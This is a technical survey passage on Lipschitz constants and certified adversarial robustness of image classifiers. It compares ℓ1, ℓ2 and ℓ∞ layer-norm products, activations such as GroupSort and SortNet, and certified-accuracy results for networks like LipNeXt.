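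The treatment of max pooling affects these numbers more than the choice of norm does. For one network with two max-pooling layers, the ℓ1 product is 8,916 with one way of writing the maximum as matrices and 357 million with another. The table uses the first method, which replaces the maximum in each window with a sum. For non-overlapping 2 × 2 windows, this gives the layer a norm of 4 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ1, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1 in both.

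If that network uses such windows, correcting both pooling layers would divide its ℓ∞ product by 16, from 392,500 to about 24,500. That is below the sharper bound of 33,280, which contains the same overcounting. The ℓ∞ ratios for these networks are therefore weak evidence about row sums. The ℓ1 ratios are free of this overcounting if the windows are separate, and they are the only measurements here of column-sum products on trained networks.

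Weight decay greatly reduces the products. On the largest of the three networks, the strongest penalty cut the ℓ∞ product from 638,800 to 20,600 and the ℓ1 product from 13,480 to 774. The sharper bounds fell proportionally less, so the ratios of product to sharper bound fell from 16.7 to 8.9 in ℓ∞ and from 11.1 to 6.3 in ℓ1. Test accuracy was 97% to 98% without the penalty and 95% to 97% with it.

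A smaller product does not guarantee a smaller true constant. Jordan and Dimakis found that, on a two-input synthetic problem, training with a penalty on squared weights gave a higher exact ℓ∞ constant than training without one. Adversarial training kept the constant lowest of the methods they tried. In their experiments, the exact constant rose during training, and so did the errors of the faster estimates. The number of epochs can therefore change the measured looseness for the same architecture and data.

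## Training a network to have a small product in a chosen norm

Most of the looseness ratios in the previous section come from networks trained without limiting the layer product. Many different weights give nearly the same function, and the ordinary training objective does not favor those with a small product. Adding the product to the objective as a penalty does, so the bound can become much tighter.

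Kuang and colleagues analyse a chain of square matrices that has no activations and must multiply to the identity. For example, W1 = [[10, 0], [0, 1]] and W2 = [[0.1, 0], [0, 1]] have an ℓ2 norm product of 10, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. They prove that the norm product falls to 1 exactly when the singular values within each matrix are all equal. Minimising the norm product in this model therefore makes the bound tight without changing the function. The proof does not extend to networks with activations, but Kuang and colleagues point to GloRo, whose norm product also became tight during training.

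A limit on the product also restricts which functions the network can compute, and this restriction depends heavily on the norm.

### What each limit allows a layer to do

An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix whose rows are perpendicular and have Euclidean length 1. It preserves the ℓ2 length of every vector, so any number of orthogonal layers has an ℓ2 product of 1. A layer that reduces the width can't preserve every length. As Luo and colleagues explain, its matrix has more columns than rows, so it must map some nonzero inputs to zero, even if its rows are perpendicular unit vectors.

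The absolute row sums of an n × n orthogonal matrix are at most √n by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and they equal √n if every entry is ±1/√n. Ten such layers with n = 1,024 have an ℓ2 product of 1 and a row-sum product of about 10^15.

In both ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the only square matrices that preserve the length of every vector are signed permutations, which reorder the entries and flip some signs. Training can rotate an orthogonal matrix in small steps, but it cannot move gradually from one signed permutation to another without changing the length of some vector.

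Limiting the sum of the absolute weights in each row to 1 tends to shrink the outputs of dense rows. Suppose a row has k nonzero weights of equal size and each input is randomly 1 or −1. If the absolute weights sum to 1, the output typically has size 1/√k, which is 1/32 for k = 1,024. If the row's Euclidean length is 1 instead, the typical size is 1 for every k. The row-sum limit therefore favours rows with a few large weights, unless the signs of the inputs match those of the weights.

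Biswas describes another effect in the same direction. His networks divide each row by the sum of its absolute values and multiply it by a trainable scale shared across the layer. The derivative of this formula jumps when a weight changes sign, and the jump can push the weight back toward zero from either side. Biswas advises against fixing the scales at 1, because the signals can then shrink exponentially with depth and slow training.

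Convolutions are more restricted even in ℓ2. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves Euclidean length only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. The LipNeXt network therefore mixes the channels at each pixel with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of the mixed channels by one pixel, and then reverses the mixing.

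### An early comparison of all three norms

In 2018, Gouk and colleagues trained the same networks with limits on each layer's ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ operator norm. After each training step, they scaled down any layer's matrix whose norm exceeded a limit λ so that its norm equaled λ. The product of the norms in a network with K layers is then at most λ^K. They chose λ using held-out images.

The table gives the percentage of unmodified test images that each network classified correctly. VGG19 is a plain convolutional network, and the Wide ResNet has connections that skip layers. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

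| Network and dataset | No limit | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 88.39 | 88.94 | 88.98 | 88.33 |
| VGG19 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 90.45 | 92.05 | 93.25 | 92.79 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.33 | 95.71 | 95.64 | 95.40 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 56.14 | 57.82 | 57.51 | 58.09 |
| VGG19 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 64.17 | 69.32 | 70.19 | 68.94 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.30 | 78.67 | 78.98 | 79.06 |

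The results for the three norms never differ by more than 1.25 points, and each norm comes first at least once. The ℓ2 runs also had a looser limit than the others, because Gouk and colleagues estimated the spectral norm with a few rounds of power iteration, which can underestimate it.

These accuracies are weak evidence about certification. Gouk and colleagues wanted better accuracy on new images, and the λ that achieves this can allow a very large product. With 19 layers, λ = 2 allows a product of up to about 524,000.

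Gouk and colleagues also fitted networks to samples of sin(x) + cos(19x)/5 for x between −5 and 5. With λ = 1, the networks failed to fit even the slow sine wave under all three norms, although the sine has Lipschitz constant 1. Gouk and colleagues suspected that the optimiser was the cause. But if these networks used ReLU, as the group's image classifiers did, no choice of weights could have fitted the sine under the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ limit.

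### Why ReLU does badly under a tight limit

*Approximation of Lipschitz Functions Using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem by Huster and colleagues (2018) about ReLU networks whose row sums are all at most 1. As the input to such a network moves along a straight line at unit speed in ℓ∞, the absolute changes in the slope of the output add up to at most 2, however deep the network is.

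A short argument gives a slightly stronger result. For each neuron, let B be the total slope change along the line plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends.

1. Each input has a constant slope of at most 1 in size, so its B is at most 2.
2. A weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 cannot have a larger B than every term in it. Biases do not affect slopes.
3. ReLU cannot increase B. Suppose a neuron's value falls below zero with slope −a and later rises above zero with slope b. Its slope must change by at least a + b in between. After ReLU, the slope goes from −a to 0 and then to b, a change of exactly a + b. If the value stays negative out to one end of the line, the end slope in B covers the difference.

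B is therefore at most 2 at the output. The absolute value function has B = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, because its slope changes by 2 and its end slopes are −1 and 1. A ReLU network under this limit can compute |x|/2, but it can't compute |x| or approximate it closely around zero. It also can't closely approximate the sine between −5 and 5, whose total slope change is about 6.6. For a single input, the same argument works with column sums if we sum B over all the neurons in a layer.

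In ℓ2, when a ReLU neuron is off, the gradient loses whatever part of its length passed through that neuron. Anil and colleagues proved that if every spectral norm is at most 1 and a single-output ReLU network has gradient length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. Neumayer and colleagues extended this to limits on ℓp norms for all p above 1, including ℓ∞, showing that at most one of the regions on which the network is linear can have the maximum slope of 1.

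The ℓ1 norm is an exception. The network ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) has weight matrices W1, the 2 × 2 identity, and W2 = [1, 1], whose columns all sum to 1. When at least one neuron is on, the gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its largest entry is 1.

These limits matter for certification even when the product equals the network's true Lipschitz constant. A network with a constant of 1 can reach that slope in only one small region and be much flatter near the data. Its margins near the data, and therefore its certified radii, are then smaller than a constant of 1 would allow.

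### Activations that lose no length

GroupSort, the sorting activation described earlier, avoids this loss. It only reorders the entries of its input, so a gradient passing back through it keeps its length in every ℓp norm. The absolute value function also works, because it only flips signs. Neumayer and colleagues show that k layers using it can fold the input repeatedly to produce a zigzag with 2^k pieces, each with slope 1 or −1. Ten layers give a total slope change of 2,046, compared with at most 2 for ReLU under the row-sum limit.

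In ℓ2, sorting a pair is equivalent to taking an absolute value between two orthogonal matrices, because

max(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2 + |x1 − x2|)/2,

and the minimum has a minus sign before the absolute value. Both matrices are [[1, 1], [1, −1]]/√2. Each has spectral norm 1, so the conversion is free in ℓ2. But each has row sums of √2, so in ℓ∞ it doubles the product, whereas sorting the pair directly adds no factor.

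Sorting removes the slope limits in both norms, but the approximation theorem of Anil and colleagues covers only networks with row-sum limits on the layers after the first.

ReLU can also avoid the loss if the layer keeps a copy of its input. The function x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has constant 1. Adding the constants of the two terms would give 3, so this approach depends on proving a bound for the whole block and using it as a single factor in the product. Convex Potential Layers (CPL) do this in ℓ2 with the formula

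x − (2 / ‖W‖2²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that ReLU networks with such skip connections can approximate any single-output function with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set.

### Neurons built for ℓ∞

Other networks replace the weighted sum altogether. In *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) let each neuron measure how far its input x is from a stored vector w:

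u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

By the triangle inequality, moving x by ε in ℓ∞ changes its ℓ∞ distance from w by at most ε. A layer of these neurons therefore has ℓ∞ constant 1 for any w, with no row sums to compute or limit. With one input and w = b = 0, the neuron computes |x| exactly. However, only the coordinate where x and w differ most affects the output, so each training step adjusts very few parameters. Zhang, Cai and colleagues eased this problem by starting with an ℓp distance for a moderate p and raising p during training.

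SortNet, from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), lets more than one coordinate contribute to a neuron's output. Each neuron adds its own vector of biases to the input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum. Sorting doesn't increase ℓ∞ distances, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. With weights (1, 0, …, 0), it is an ℓ∞-distance neuron.

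In practice SortNet fixes the coefficients at 1 − ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², and so on, for some ρ between 0 and 1. They add up to at most 1, so training only has to adjust the biases, which need no limit. This choice also avoids sorting during training, because if each value is dropped with probability ρ, the largest remaining one equals, on average, the same weighted sum.

### Certified accuracies

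Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. For ℓ2, LipNeXt has the highest figures among the Lipschitz-based networks that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson compare, except for one CIFAR-10 result without extra training data. The table gives its best results in percent.

| Dataset | Accuracy without perturbation | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
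|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

LipNeXt, whose ImageNet networks have 2 billion parameters, keeps its matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by a small rotation at every training step. It approximates the rotation with a few terms of a series and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch by setting all singular values back to 1. Brau and colleagues caution that training in reduced precision makes the guarantee depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

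Training data also has a large effect. The CIFAR results above come from a network with 512 million parameters, trained with extra images from a diffusion model. Without the extra images, the best LipNeXt result on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 is 73.2%. At 108/255, an older network using Almost-Orthogonal Layers (AOL) certifies 49.0% without extra images, compared with 45.9% for LipNeXt, but the AOL network is less accurate on unperturbed images.

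For ℓ∞, SortNet in 2022 certified about 57% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2/255 and about 40% at 8/255, with accuracies of about 68% and 55% on unperturbed images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still uses SortNet as a baseline. It also cites work that reached leading ℓ∞ results by converting the ℓ2 radii from randomised smoothing, whose guarantees hold only with high probability.

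The ℓ2 certificate at radius 36/255 and the ℓ∞ certificate at radius 8/255 do not imply each other. An ℓ2 ball would need a radius of 1.74, about 12 times 36/255, to cover the ℓ∞ ball. We therefore cannot conclude from the 81.7% for ℓ2 and the 40% for ℓ∞ that ℓ2 training is twice as good.

*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) reports a case where this mismatch matters. Liang and Huang used ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 to attack a CIFAR-10 network whose orthogonal convolutions limited its layer norms in ℓ2. Only 8.4% of its predictions remained correct, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. Liang and Huang take the low figure as a reason to doubt norm limits, but the limits were not in the norm used for the attack.

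### Penalising the ℓ2 product directly

The ℓ2 networks above give every layer a constant of at most 1. Kuang and colleagues limit only the product, so one layer can stretch more if another stretches less. Their training objective is

loss + μ · (layer product),

where μ is a positive number. From time to time they multiply μ by the current product divided by the target, which strengthens the penalty if the product is too large and weakens it if there is room to spare.

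They also replace ReLU with a cosine and sine pair. Each hidden value z becomes two numbers, s · cos(z/s) and s · sin(z/s), where s is a trainable positive scale. The derivatives are −sin(z/s) and cos(z/s), whose squares add up to 1, so the activation preserves the ℓ2 length of every small change. Adjusting s during training takes the place of diagonal rescaling. The activation would be less suitable in ℓ1, where the absolute values of the derivatives can add up to √2.

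The waves also remove looseness caused by biases. Two sine neurons with equal outgoing weights and biases that differ by π cancel completely, but their layer product is still positive. Any sum of shifted sines can be written as A cos(x) + B sin(x). In this case the weights A and B are both zero, so the layer product is zero too.

Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers at ten targets between 10 and 100. They compared their method with CPL, AOL and two other designs, Sandwich and SLL, whose formulas automatically satisfy a semidefinite Lipschitz bound. The table gives the training loss (lower is better) at three of the targets.

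| Target for the ℓ2 constant | CPL | Sandwich | ReLU with penalised product | Waves with penalised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 × 10^−4 | 4.4 × 10^−4 | 3.3 × 10^−3 | 5.5 × 10^−4 |
| 27.8 | 1.0 × 10^−5 | 4.9 × 10^−6 | 2.0 × 10^−5 | 1.7 × 10^−6 |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10^−7 | 2.1 × 10^−8 | 1.5 × 10^−8 | 8.4 × 10^−9 |

The waves had the lowest loss at seven targets, and CPL did at the three smallest. At a target of 100, even the ReLU network with a penalised product had a lower loss than Sandwich, so the simple bound was not a disadvantage there. At a target of 10, the ReLU network's loss was about 11 times that of CPL, which fits the finding that ReLU does worst under tight limits.

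In a second experiment, they trained autoencoders (networks that compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it) with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a learned, weighted version of ℓ2. The waves reduced the training error by 12% to 24% compared with principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method. The other Lipschitz-constrained networks were at best marginally better than PCA.

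This is good evidence that a trained ℓ2 product can compete with semidefinite designs on small problems. But both experiments use MNIST, and test accuracy in the first was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target. Kuang and colleagues do not report certified accuracies, so it is unclear whether the lower loss would lead to larger certified radii.

### Small norms and resistance to attacks

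A penalty on layer norms does not by itself make a network harder to attack. Liang and Huang trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the average ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the layers. They attacked the networks with ℓ∞ perturbations of 1/255, because at 4/255 almost no predictions stayed correct. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly under attack, with a weak penalty (weight 10^−4) and a strong one (10^−2).

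| Network | No penalty | ℓ1, weak | ℓ1, strong | ℓ∞, weak | ℓ∞, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 56.5 | 60.8 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 24.5 | 38.9 | 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 28.6 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 28.1 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 23.2 |

The strong penalty reduced robustness in all eight cases. Liang and Huang also found that adversarially trained networks had ℓ∞ layer norms similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks, despite being far more robust. They explain this by the difference between global and local behaviour. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how steep the network is near the image, and a network can have small slopes near all the data while being arbitrarily steep elsewhere.

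This doesn't conflict with the certified results above, because a large product makes the certified radius small without making the network itself fragile.

The experiment is also a weak test of the layer product, because the penalty covers only convolutional and fully connected layers. Networks such as ResNet-18 normally follow each convolution with batch normalisation. Halving the convolution's weights also halves the standard deviation that batch normalisation divides by, so the penalty falls while the network's function barely changes. Gouk and colleagues avoided this by limiting the norm of the batch normalisation layers as well.

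Training can reduce even a penalty on the full product by shrinking the last layer, which does not enlarge any certified radius. Training methods for certified networks therefore also reward large margins. Brau and colleagues describe losses that penalise any image whose margin is below √2 · L · ε, the margin required for an ℓ2 certificate of radius ε.
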